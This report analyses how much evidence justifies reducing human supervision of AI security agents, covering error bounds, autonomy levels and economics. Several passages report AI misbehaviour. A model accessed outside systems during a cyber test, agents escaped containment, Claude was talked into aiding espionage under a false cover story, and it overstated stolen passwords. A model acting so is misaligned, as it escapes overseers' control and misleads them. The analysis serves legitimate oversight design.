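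## What evidence would justify less supervision

A manager who lets an agent act alone, or an insurer who covers its mistakes, needs to know how often the agent is wrong. A company can estimate this by checking a sample of the agent's actions. The sample size depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do, and may range from a few dozen checks for some kinds of action to many thousands for others.

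### How many faultless actions are enough

If an agent is wrong with probability p on each action, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing n actions without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 actions without a mistake, while one that is wrong 5% of the time has a 0.6% chance. After n faultless actions, statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would have produced that result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate, called the 95% upper bound, is about 3/n (the rule of three). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 faultless trials and 5.8% after 50.

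In the payment-system example, human review stops being worth its cost once the agent is wrong less than once in 1,600 actions. 3/n falls to that level after about 4,800 actions without a mistake. If reviewers find one mistake, the company needs a total of about 7,600 actions, and if they find two, about 10,100. At $50 a check, even the shortest test costs $240,000, although the checks also stop most mistakes during the test.

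In the cost model, a company needs to see roughly 3qH/(c + D) faultless actions before reducing supervision, so reducing the harm from a mistake reduces the evidence needed in the same proportion. The number is about 117 for the server in the live attack, where waiting is expensive, and 24 for the email quarantine, where a mistake costs only $500.

An agent whose error rate is within the permitted limit can still fail the test. One that errs on average once in 3,200 actions, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 4,800 actions without a mistake. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI control programs, shows that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. A company should therefore plan for a larger sample than the minimum.

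An agent that passes the test may still make too many mistakes to ignore. At one error in 1,600 changes, the mistakes in 10,000 unreviewed changes would cost about $625,000. Reviewing all 10,000 would cost the same, including the cost of mistakes that reviewers miss.

#### Why approvals are weaker evidence

Most companies have a record of which actions people approved, but not of which were right. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) criticises the rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, because such an agent could still have an error rate as high as 25.9%. The paper instead bases the number of consecutive approvals on the error rate a company will tolerate, requiring 29 for a limit of 10%, 149 for 2% and 598 for 0.5%. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which develops software that controls agents' actions.

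Taneja and Weber warn that a clean record under review may reflect the reviewer rather than the agent. The payment-system agent would need about 4,800 consecutive approvals if reviewers caught every mistake, about 6,000 if they caught 80%, and about 35,000 if they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did. A smaller sample that experts examine carefully is usually better evidence than a long list of quick approvals.

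Taneja and Weber's rule also restarts the count after every rejection. They calculate that an agent that is wrong exactly 10% of the time would need 202 actions on average to get 29 approvals in a row. They present this as the effort the rule requires, but it also undermines the 95% confidence, since a bad agent with unlimited attempts will eventually pass. A company can avoid this by fixing the number of actions in advance and counting every mistake among them.

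### The limits of testing

Testing extremely reliable systems long enough to observe a failure can be impossible in practice. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

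Fixing faults as they appear takes too long to reach the required reliability. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers repeatedly tested and repaired a program. The program would have become reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) argues that the reliability required of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". However, Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) shows that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though Ashmore doubted that measurement would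 be practical in all cases.

One error in 1,600 is a modest claim by these standards. Butler and Finelli also identified an exception that fits some security work: a system that acts rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, showing even their extreme level of reliability would take about 1.3 years. An agent that proposes one server change a day could work through thousands of saved cases in a week. But someone has to establish the right answer to each case, and Butler and Finelli noted that this often takes much longer than running the test.

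### Why a good record may not carry over

The rule of three assumes that future actions will resemble the ones in the sample. Security work strains that assumption in three ways.

#### Attackers choose the inputs

An agent may close 4,800 alerts correctly because none of them came from an attacker who had studied it. If an attacker discovers that the agent always dismisses activity labelled as scheduled maintenance, the attacker can use that label every time, and the agent will wrongly dismiss every one of those alerts, however low its average error rate was before.

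*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to guarantee safety against an adaptive adversary. The procedure it tested never gave a false assurance, but it also certified none of the safe systems, although the researchers had required it to certify at least 80% of them.

Attackers design emails and logins to deceive human analysts as well as agents, and a good past record does not guarantee that either will catch a new trick. A company therefore needs evidence that the agent does no worse than its staff under attack, which it can gather by paying testers to try to fool both. The comparison is not entirely even, because an attacker can buy the same agent and practise against it in private. Random audits provide limited protection, because if auditors check one closed alert in a hundred, a successful trick will work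 about 100 times on average before they see it.

#### Updates change the agent

When a vendor replaces the underlying model, the company's record is of an agent it no longer uses. The new version may be better on average but worse at the one task the company has delegated.

To avoid repeating all the human work, the company can run the new version on 4,800 saved cases with known answers and have people review only those where the verdict has changed. If 48 verdicts differ, reviewing them takes 24 hours at half an hour each, compared with 2,400 hours for the full set. This method is much harder to use for an agent whose actions affect what happens next, because the saved record doesn't contain the results of actions the old version never took.

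*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes accepting an update only if the evidence meets two conditions. It must show a worthwhile gain on at least one main measure, even at the lower end of the margin of error, and it must show that no protected measure has fallen by more than a small, agreed amount. An update that speeds up investigations, for example, would need evidence that the agent does not miss noticeably more attacks as a result.

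Small tests often can't show whether an agent is reliable enough to need less supervision. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after changes, therefore allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. In its worked example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, but after 50 trials the lower bound on its success rate is only 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive. In such cases, it is sensible to keep the old level of supervision and run more trials.

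#### Rare disasters may not appear in the sample

An agent that makes a $50 million mistake once in 100,000 actions costs $500 per action on average, ten times the cost of a human check. Yet the mistake would have only about a 5% chance of appearing in 4,800 actions. Ruling out that error rate would take about 300,000 actions without such a mistake.

Even a very large record can contain few examples of some types of decision. In the purchasing records that Pal and Bhattacharya studied, with about 1.6 million events, 12.5% of the decisions belonged to types that appeared fewer than 1,000 times. These types were narrow, defined by the situation and the next step. At least some of them would have too few examples to show that an agent handles them reliably.

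The best response here is to limit the loss rather than try to measure the risk. An hourly cap on laptop isolations limits the loss however badly the agent reasons. A company can also stage rare situations in a test network. But the limit has to hold, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had first got past the barrier meant to contain them. Engineers should therefore enforce such limits outside the agent and test them separately.

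### What each kind of evidence can show

No single test answers all these doubts, but companies can combine several.

| Evidence | What people can learn from it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Whether the agent can do a defined task | How it copes with the company's own systems and habits |
| Simulated networks | What it does over many steps, including harmful ones | Whether it acts the same way on a live network with active defenders |
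| Silent running beside analysts | How often its verdicts match theirs on live alerts | Mistakes they share, and the effects of actions it never took |
| Audited samples of live work | The error rate under present conditions | Rare mistakes, and harm done before the audit |
| Planted tests | Whether it recognises known kinds of attack | Attacks that nobody thought to plant |
| Incident records | How it has failed, and whether a repair works | Failures that nobody noticed |
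| Safety cases | Whether all the evidence supports the conclusion | Assumptions that nobody questioned |

Silent running suits a SOC because analysts already investigate the alerts. The agent reaches its own verdict on each one, nobody acts on it, and a senior analyst settles disagreements between the agent and the analysts. But real attacks are scarce. If 0.31% of alerts are real, 4,800 alerts contain only about 15 attacks. An agent that recognised all 15 could still miss up to 18% of attacks overall. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 real attacks, or roughly 97,000 alerts.

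Planted attacks can fill much of that gap. Testers could add 300 imitation attacks to the live alerts within a few weeks. If the agent caught them all, the company would have good evidence that it can detect attacks of those kinds. Silent running would show how often the agent raises false alarms on normal traffic.

Audited samples can also help a company set the rule for when an agent may act alone. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a pilot in which an automatic checker selects the agent's answers that are good enough to release. The researchers randomly vary the checker's strictness across tasks, and experts examine the answers that pass. The company then picks the rule that releases the most answers while keeping the error rate below its limit.

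The method tests all the candidate rules together, which matters because the more rules a company tries, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. If a company tested 20 rules separately at 95% confidence, and all were slightly too lax, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 64%.

Incident records provide real, difficult test cases. OpenAI replayed some situations in which a model had misbehaved to see whether new safeguards would catch the misbehavior. Such records are better for testing a fix than for estimating an error rate, because they contain only the failures that people discovered.

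#### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For an agent that isolates laptops, the claims might be that wrong isolations do little harm, that staff can reverse them quickly and that the hourly limit on isolations works. Writing these claims down makes it clear that a 98% benchmark score supports none of them.

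OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases, with a review before a model moves from research to staff use to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had begun rewriting its safety rules in August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cyber test. Under the earlier rules, set out in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal group recommended safeguards, company leaders approved or rejected them, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. A safety case would be more convincing if people with no stake in the release also tried to find fault with it.

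Experience in other industries is a reason for caution. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that expensive analyses showing accidents to be sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong", and not because of human wickedness. A calculation may be correct but rest on a false assumption. If a company is only 90% sure that its test cases resemble live ones, a statistical bound based on those cases cannot make it 95% sure of the result.

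### Choosing which cases people review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the least human review needed to meet a reliability target. The researchers work mainly at Scale AI, which sells AI data and evaluation services. They applied the method to 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan.

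Each system answers the question and states its confidence. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the company accepts the answer, and otherwise a person reviews the case. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

(share accepted × success rate of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold using half the cases, aiming five percentage points above the target. They then fixed the threshold and tested it on the other half. An arrangement qualified only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability, not the estimate alone, reached the target. Testing on separate cases prevents a threshold from passing merely because it suited the cases used to choose it.

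With a target of 76%, the rule for Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 264 of the 375 test cases, and about 221 of those answers were right. Assuming that people would get 90% of the other 111 right, the estimated reliability is 85.6%, with a lower bound of 82.6%, so the arrangement qualified. On the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 alone was about as accurate as Sonnet 5 alone (72.8% compared with 72.5%). But people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4, compared with 29.6% with Sonnet 5, because GPT-5.4's stated confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes.

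GLM-5.2's estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but it failed because the lower bound of the estimate was 72.5%. Across all the systems and targets, 95% of the arrangements qualified with the five-point margin and only 46% without it.

#### The effect of weaker reviewers

The results depend heavily on how reliable human reviewers are assumed to be. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered the assumed success of human review from 0.90 to 0.80, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. The agents' answers were the same, but each review added less reliability, so more cases needed one. At 0.80, the rule sent every case to a person in 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target.

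A review succeeds when the reviewer catches a mistake or accepts a correct answer, so the success rate can differ from the catch rate. Suppose the agent is wrong in half the cases it sends to people, who catch 54% of those mistakes and never reject a right answer. Review then succeeds 77% of the time. Sonnet 5's arrangement, which needed at least 67.7%, would still qualify, but GPT-5.4's, which needed 80.5%, would not. A company that overestimates its reviewers may therefore approve an arrangement that misses its target.

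The method has had a real test on medical questions but not on security work, and no clinician reviewed the cases that the rule sent to people. A target of 76% is far below what most live security actions need. Even after 375 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.8%, about 13 times the payment system's threshold. An attacker might also find inputs that make a security agent confidently wrong, so the company would have to test the confidence signal under attack.

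### Widening authority one action at a time

An agent may be reliable at one task and untested at another, so it makes little sense to give it a single level of autonomy. Ghanem and Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, both recommend setting the level separately for each type of action, and their scales of autonomy are almost the same. Zeltser, a security practitioner, suggests considering whether the agent reads, writes, sends, spends or deletes.

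| Ghanem's level | Zeltser's name | How the work is done |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Manual | A person does it |
| L1 | Advisory | The agent recommends and a person acts |
| L2 | Supervised | The agent acts after a person approves each action |
| L3 | Conditional | The agent acts within limits that a person set in advance |
| L4 | Independent | The agent acts and people learn of it afterwards, if at all |

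Ghanem sets the highest permitted level using the same five criteria used for containment: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure. Time-criticality compares the time available with the time a competent person needs for review. For verifiability, a second AI model counts as an independent check only if its measured ρ is close to 1.

L4 requires an action to be harmless, quickly reversible and little exposed to attackers, with a good independent check. L3 suits actions that meet all but one of those conditions, or urgent actions that people can either reverse or verify. If an action is harmful or hard to undo, and there is time to review it, the limit is L2. The limit is L1 for actions that have no independent check and are either harmful or exposed to attackers. People always decide whether to change the limits or replace the model.

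Zeltser's matrix is a table for recording such decisions. Each row covers one workflow and lists the level of autonomy, the accountable person, the point at which someone can intervene, the remaining risk and the events that reopen the decision. Every grant of authority expires on a set date unless someone renews it. In a summary published by SANS, Zeltser adds that a significant change of model should also reopen the decision, because the agent earned its autonomy with the old one.

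In one of Zeltser's examples of these triggers, an agent that removes phishing emails might lose its autonomy after removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. If it removes 1,000 messages a quarter and is wrong on average once in 1,000, it has about a 26% chance of reaching that limit in any quarter. A limit based on the error rate would avoid penalising an accurate agent for handling more messages.

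Neither scheme has been tested as a whole. Ghanem reports no new experiment and leaves each company to define "high" and "low". Nobody seems to have compared teams that use Zeltser's matrix with teams that don't. Both schemes are best understood as ways to organise a decision, and each company has to supply the error rates and costs from its own evidence.

### Three actions compared

A company might fill in the matrix like this for three common actions:

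| Action | Level | Accountable person | Where people intervene | Remaining risk | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close alerts caused by authorised scans | Conditional | Head of the SOC | Analysts audit a random sample each week | An attacker takes over a scanner | A missed planted attack, a new model or 90 days |
| Isolate a staff laptop | Conditional | Head of the SOC | An analyst reviews it within 30 minutes | An attacker provokes false isolations | A failed reconnection, a new model or 90 days |
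| Patch a live payment system | Supervised | Head of payments | A manager approves after automatic tests | The patch leaves the flaw open | A faulty patch, a new model or 90 days |

Closing an alert as false is risky by Ghanem's criteria, although it seems the safest of the three because it changes no system. If the alert was real, the harm could be large. An analyst can reopen the alert but has no reason to, attackers can influence the evidence, and there is rarely an independent check. The conditions for L1 and L2 both fit, so a person would have to handle or approve every closure.

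The cost model, by contrast, favors less review. In the earlier example of an agent that is right 99% of the time, about three of the 98,696 alerts it dismissed were real. Reviewing every dismissed alert at $50 each would be worthwhile only if a missed attack cost more than about $2 million. This assumes the agent catches 99% of attacks, and showing that takes hundreds of real or planted attacks. Until then, the company could begin reducing supervision with alerts whose innocent cause a simple program can confirm, such as a scan from a listed machine at its scheduled time. L3 is reasonable for these alerts because the program provides an independent check.

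An agent can start isolating laptops at L3 with much less evidence, because isolation is urgent, affects one employee and is easy to undo. At the earlier figures of $100 for a wrong isolation and $2,000 for delay during a real attack, acting at once is cheaper even if nine in ten isolations are wrong. The company mainly needs to know that its staff can reconnect the laptops and that the hourly limit works. Fifty-nine successful reconnections in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that reconnection fails less than 5% of the time.

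Patches to a live payment system need a person's approval for longer. A faulty patch could cost $100,000, and restoring the old software does not recover payments that have already gone to the wrong account. L2 is suitable because there is usually time for an urgent review. At one patch a day, it would take about 13 years to collect 4,800 patches without a fault.

The company can shorten that by making mistakes cheaper. Ghanem would allow L3 for patches that pass fixed tests and go first to a small group of systems, with an independent check and automatic rollback. If those systems handled 1% of payments and any fault appeared there, a mistake would cost about $1,000. Review would then be worthwhile only if more than 6.25% of patches were faulty, and about 48 patches without a fault would be enough to show that the rate was lower. But a small release reveals only faults that disrupt payments.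 If a patch left the original flaw open, payments would continue normally until an attacker exploited the flaw, so someone would still have to check that it was gone.

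## Whether supervision is what limits the value of the work

A company that gathers this evidence and stops checking an agent's patches will gain little if its customers take six months to install the patches. Reducing supervision raises the value of the work only where supervision is what limits that value. Catalini, Hui and Wu claim that it usually is, across the whole economy. Their claim depends on four premises, all of which must hold for the same piece of work.

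| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Agents are capable enough | A better model produces much more useful work with the same reviewers |
| Their output is worth little until someone trusts it | Companies benefit from output that nobody has checked |
| Trust comes mainly from human checking | Automatic tests, limits on access or insurance replace human review without more harm |
| Human checking is scarce | Extra reviewers leave the amount of finished work unchanged |

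### What a better model changed

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Mosk compared the public vulnerability records of 13 large US members of Project Glasswing with those of technology firms that could not use Mythos Preview because Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China and Russia. Relative to those firms, the members more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

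If reviewers had already been the limit at these companies, a better model would mostly have lengthened their queues. Until the spring of 2026, therefore, finding flaws seems to have limited the companies more than reviewing them did. However, public records leave out flaws that are still waiting for review. Within a month, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. They had not yet disclosed most of them, so a queue did form. The companies may also have moved staff onto review.

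The effect on attacks is less clear. The share of the members' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. But the number exploited did not change, and a doubling of disclosures would lower the share by itself. Mosk's interpretation is that defenders found flaws before attackers did. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many of the extra flaws attackers would have found.

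### Open-ended work and local knowledge

Agents may also be less capable than their test results suggest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI performs much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, and that the gap is growing. In their own evaluation, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced when attempting open-ended AI research.

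The same distinction applies in security, though that evaluation did not cover it. Breaking into AISI's Zero Energy network took a lot of ingenuity, but the goal was clear and success was easy to confirm. No comparable test can establish which of several thousand findings a particular business should fix first. Analysts at the university SOC changed about a third of their agent's verdicts, partly because they knew what was normal on a student network.

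Reviewers like these supply knowledge the agent lacks. Removing them would make the work worse, so the limit here is what the agent can do or what it has been told. A company can find out whether review is the limit by recording what careful reviewers change. If they change almost nothing but catch errors planted to test their attention, review is more likely to be the limit.

### What unchecked work is worth

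Much routine work is useful even before anyone trusts it, though a change to a payment system is worth little until someone does. Automatic blocking at the Illinois research centre was useful despite its many mistakes because each mistake did little harm. Even an unverified vulnerability report can have some value, since some maintainers have asked Anthropic for findings that nobody has reviewed.

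Whether people have to check an agent's work depends on what a machine can test. A program can confirm that an input crashes the software, but today's automated tests still pass many faulty patches. People still have to find those patches, though better tests would reduce that work.

### Checking or fixing

Anthropic's explanations of its backlog differ. On its dashboard, it calls independent human triage and review "the rate limiting step" in disclosing vulnerabilities. In May, it described the bottleneck more broadly as people's capacity to triage and report flaws and to design and deploy patches. Only part of that work is supervision. By November, at least 3,006 reports acknowledged by maintainers had no known patch. If the outside firms could review findings instantly, most of the additional reports would also be left waiting for patches.

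If maintainers could be certain that every report was true, they would save the time they now spend on false reports and on deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability. That could help a great deal at curl, where assessing a report usually takes longer than fixing the bug. But a developer also has to understand a flaw to repair it. In the earlier example of a ten-hour repair, understanding the flaw took eight hours, and most of that time would still be needed. Trustworthy patches would save more time than trustworthy reports, but AI is less reliable at writing patches for complex flaws than at finding them.

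Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, similarly expects the shortage to move towards maintainers' review and release work as finding candidate flaws becomes easy. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) concludes that better ranking cannot solve the problem when work arrives faster than people can process it, or when the people with free time cannot do the work that is waiting. For instance, an idle web developer may be unable to repair a payroll database that another team owns.

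Too many findings can also make the sorting worse. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this with a load, L, which is the number of findings that need action divided by the number staff can sort. When L is above 1, the quality of triage is:

1 / (1 + γ(L − 1))

Here γ (gamma) is how sensitive staff are to overload. If γ is 1 and three times as many findings arrive as staff can sort, the quality of their sorting falls to a third of normal, and they handle some minor flaws before dangerous ones. The paper assumes this relationship but does not measure it. If it is roughly right, a company that buys a more productive agent without adding staff could become less secure.

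Under the same model, slow repair may become more harmful as AI speeds up attackers. A flaw is exposed from the time attackers have a reliable exploit until someone fixes it. If a repair takes 30 days and attackers need 20 to write an exploit, the flaw is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 10 days, the exposure doubles to 20 days, even though the repair takes no longer.

### Restricted access to the strongest models

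Some companies cannot use the most capable models for security work, however many reviewers they have. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

OpenAI took a more open approach. It had started a scheme for verified users in February, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it added levels that gave more capability to users who passed stricter verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic has since widened access too. In August it announced, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), that its code-scanning product would include Mythos 5. It also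 announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

Anthropic and OpenAI both give approved users models that refuse fewer security requests. In October, Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its verification scheme with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI now calls its equivalent Daybreak Trusted Access and divides it into Blue and Red.

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply |
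|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Triage, code review, incident response, testing patches | Organisations and individuals |
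| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised assessments, vulnerability research | Businesses |

These restrictions affect some jobs far more than others. Reviewing code, patching known flaws or triaging alerts with Anthropic's general models requires no approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is a small obstacle for a SOC. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower. Specialized Access has no target, because Anthropic examines each application in depth with the US government. At OpenAI, even a company with Blue access gets the standard refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra unless it also has Red.

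A security firm also needs separate approval from Anthropic to use this access for its customers. If it sells a managed service, it may give customers only finished work that its staff have reviewed. The firm would therefore have to keep its reviewers even if it could show that they no longer caught anything. OpenAI does not let companies extend Daybreak access to customers, and directs them to a separate partner programme.

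### The pace of organisational change

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in its capabilities will. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and see identifying a bottleneck as the first step towards easing it. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, for example, they would ask how to make drug testing faster. They made this argument while launching STABL, a non-profit to study such bottlenecks, so they have an interest in the subject being seen as important.

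Some evidence from security operations centres (SOCs) fits the view that factors other than supervision limit the value of the work. Organisations that adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot did not show a clear gain in speed until the third month, perhaps because people needed time to learn the tool. Analysts made the decisions throughout, so the gain did not come from removing them. Incomplete logs and equipment lists can also limit how useful an agent is.

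The organisational explanation partly overlaps with the one about supervision. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives safety concerns as a major reason why AI spreads slowly in some fields. Human approval is one way organisations respond to such concerns. A company could separate the two explanations by removing approval for one group of low-risk actions and changing nothing else. If the amount of useful work barely changed, missing data or slow procedures would be the more likely limit. Nobody seems to have published such a trial in security.

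### What attackers can and cannot show

Attackers provide a comparison because they lose little from most of their agents' errors, while the owner of the attacked system bears most of the damage. If a failed break-in wastes $1 of computing, paying $50 for a human check is not worthwhile, even for an agent that fails nine times in ten.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic attributes to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, including the start of each active attack and the final choice of data to steal. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the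 result. At ten minutes for each four-hour run, one person could review the work of 24 agents.

The attackers still had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operation used a 2025 model, and newer ones may need less checking.

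In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent. Ransomware locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that a person chose the victim and set up the infrastructure, while the agent carried out most of the attack. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) reports that the agent never saved the key to the locked data, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quotes an analyst who took this as a sign of an unskilled human operator. A brief human check might have caught the mistake, but it hurt the victim far more than the attacker.

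These cases show that agents can do most of the work in a real attack with few human decisions. They also support the cost model, since the spies kept human approval for steps where a mistake could have exposed them. They do not show that defenders would gain as much by reviewing less, because a defender such as a hospital cannot ignore the damage an agent does along the way, as an attacker can. Two cases that investigators happened to discover also cannot show how often such attacks fail.

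Attackers face limits on access too. The spies had to persuade Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms before it would help. If supervision were the main limit on defenders, attackers might be expected to gain an advantage, but Mosk found no rise in the number of exploited vulnerabilities at the Glasswing companies. That finding covers only a few months at companies with unusually good defences.

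### Jobs, pay and the money at stake

If human judgement has become scarce, employers should be competing for people who have it. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* reports that the G7 countries had 9.5% more cybersecurity job postings in the six months ending in March 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. Postings with senior titles grew 65%, and those with junior titles grew 5.9%. In the United States, the median advertised salary was 14.9% higher in postings that required AI skills than in cybersecurity postings overall.

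The difference in growth between senior and junior jobs is less dramatic than it looks, because senior titles made up only 6.7% of postings and junior titles 0.7%. If those shares describe the starting period, the other 92.6% grew by about 5.5%, almost the same as the junior jobs. Employers may also have given existing jobs more senior titles. The higher pay may partly reflect seniority, and not every posting leads to a hire. The figures are consistent with a shortage of experienced reviewers but are weak evidence that AI caused one.

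In a survey of 8,000 security leaders by Cisco, which sells security products, 36% named AI-powered defence among their main investments for the next two years, and 25% named people. The lower figure for people may suggest that leaders do not see reviewers as the main shortage, but they could also be hoping that AI will relieve it.

AI has also changed which software independent researchers work on. These researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws to companies, did not have Mythos Preview. Mosk found that after the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month, so AI seems to have redirected their work without reducing overall demand for it.

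Prices are harder to compare. ARTEMIS, a research prototype, cost $18 to $59 an hour, but that covered only its models. A buyer needs to know what a finished, reviewed result costs from an agent and from a professional.

There seems to be no sound estimate of how much value is lost because too few people are available to check security agents' work. Spending on security staff would be a poor substitute for one. If a team costs $2 million a year and uses a quarter of its time to check agents, ending the checks would free at most $500,000 of staff time. The work left undone for lack of reviewers could be worth far more than that if it would have fixed a flaw that attackers later used, or almost nothing if attackers never found the flaw. An estimate would need to account for both the value of that work and the harm the checks prevent.

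### Which limit binds first

The evidence points to different limits in different kinds of security work.

| Kind of work | Limit that appears to bind first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in open-source software | Maintainers' time to understand, fix and release | Fairly strong |
| Flaws in a large company's own code | Finding them until spring 2026, and now probably sorting and fixing them | Moderate |
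| Penetration tests | Access to the strongest models, then a person to keep the agent within scope | Weak |
| Reading alerts | Connecting the agent to good records and local knowledge | Moderate |
| Closing alerts | Human checking, because few other sources can reveal a missed attack | Moderate |
| Containing attacks | Recognising the attack, then approval if a mistake would be expensive | Weak |

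The economists' claim fits best where an agent closes alerts, and where an approved testing firm needs someone to watch for attacks on the wrong target. It partly fits open-source work, because maintainers spend much of their time working out whether reports matter, but they would still have to write and release the fixes. It fits least well for alerts that nobody reads today, because an agent could pass the worrying ones to an analyst without anyone first checking its verdict on the rest.

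Recognising an attack can delay containment more than waiting for approval does, as happened in the Illinois attack. Approval becomes the main delay when an agent recognises an attack within minutes but the system it would disconnect is too important for an action envelope to cover.

A company can look for what limits its output by adding a little capacity at one stage and counting the finished work. If it lends its patching team another reviewer for a month and the number of patches reaching customers doesn't rise, review was not the limit. It can then try adding someone to test and install the patches.
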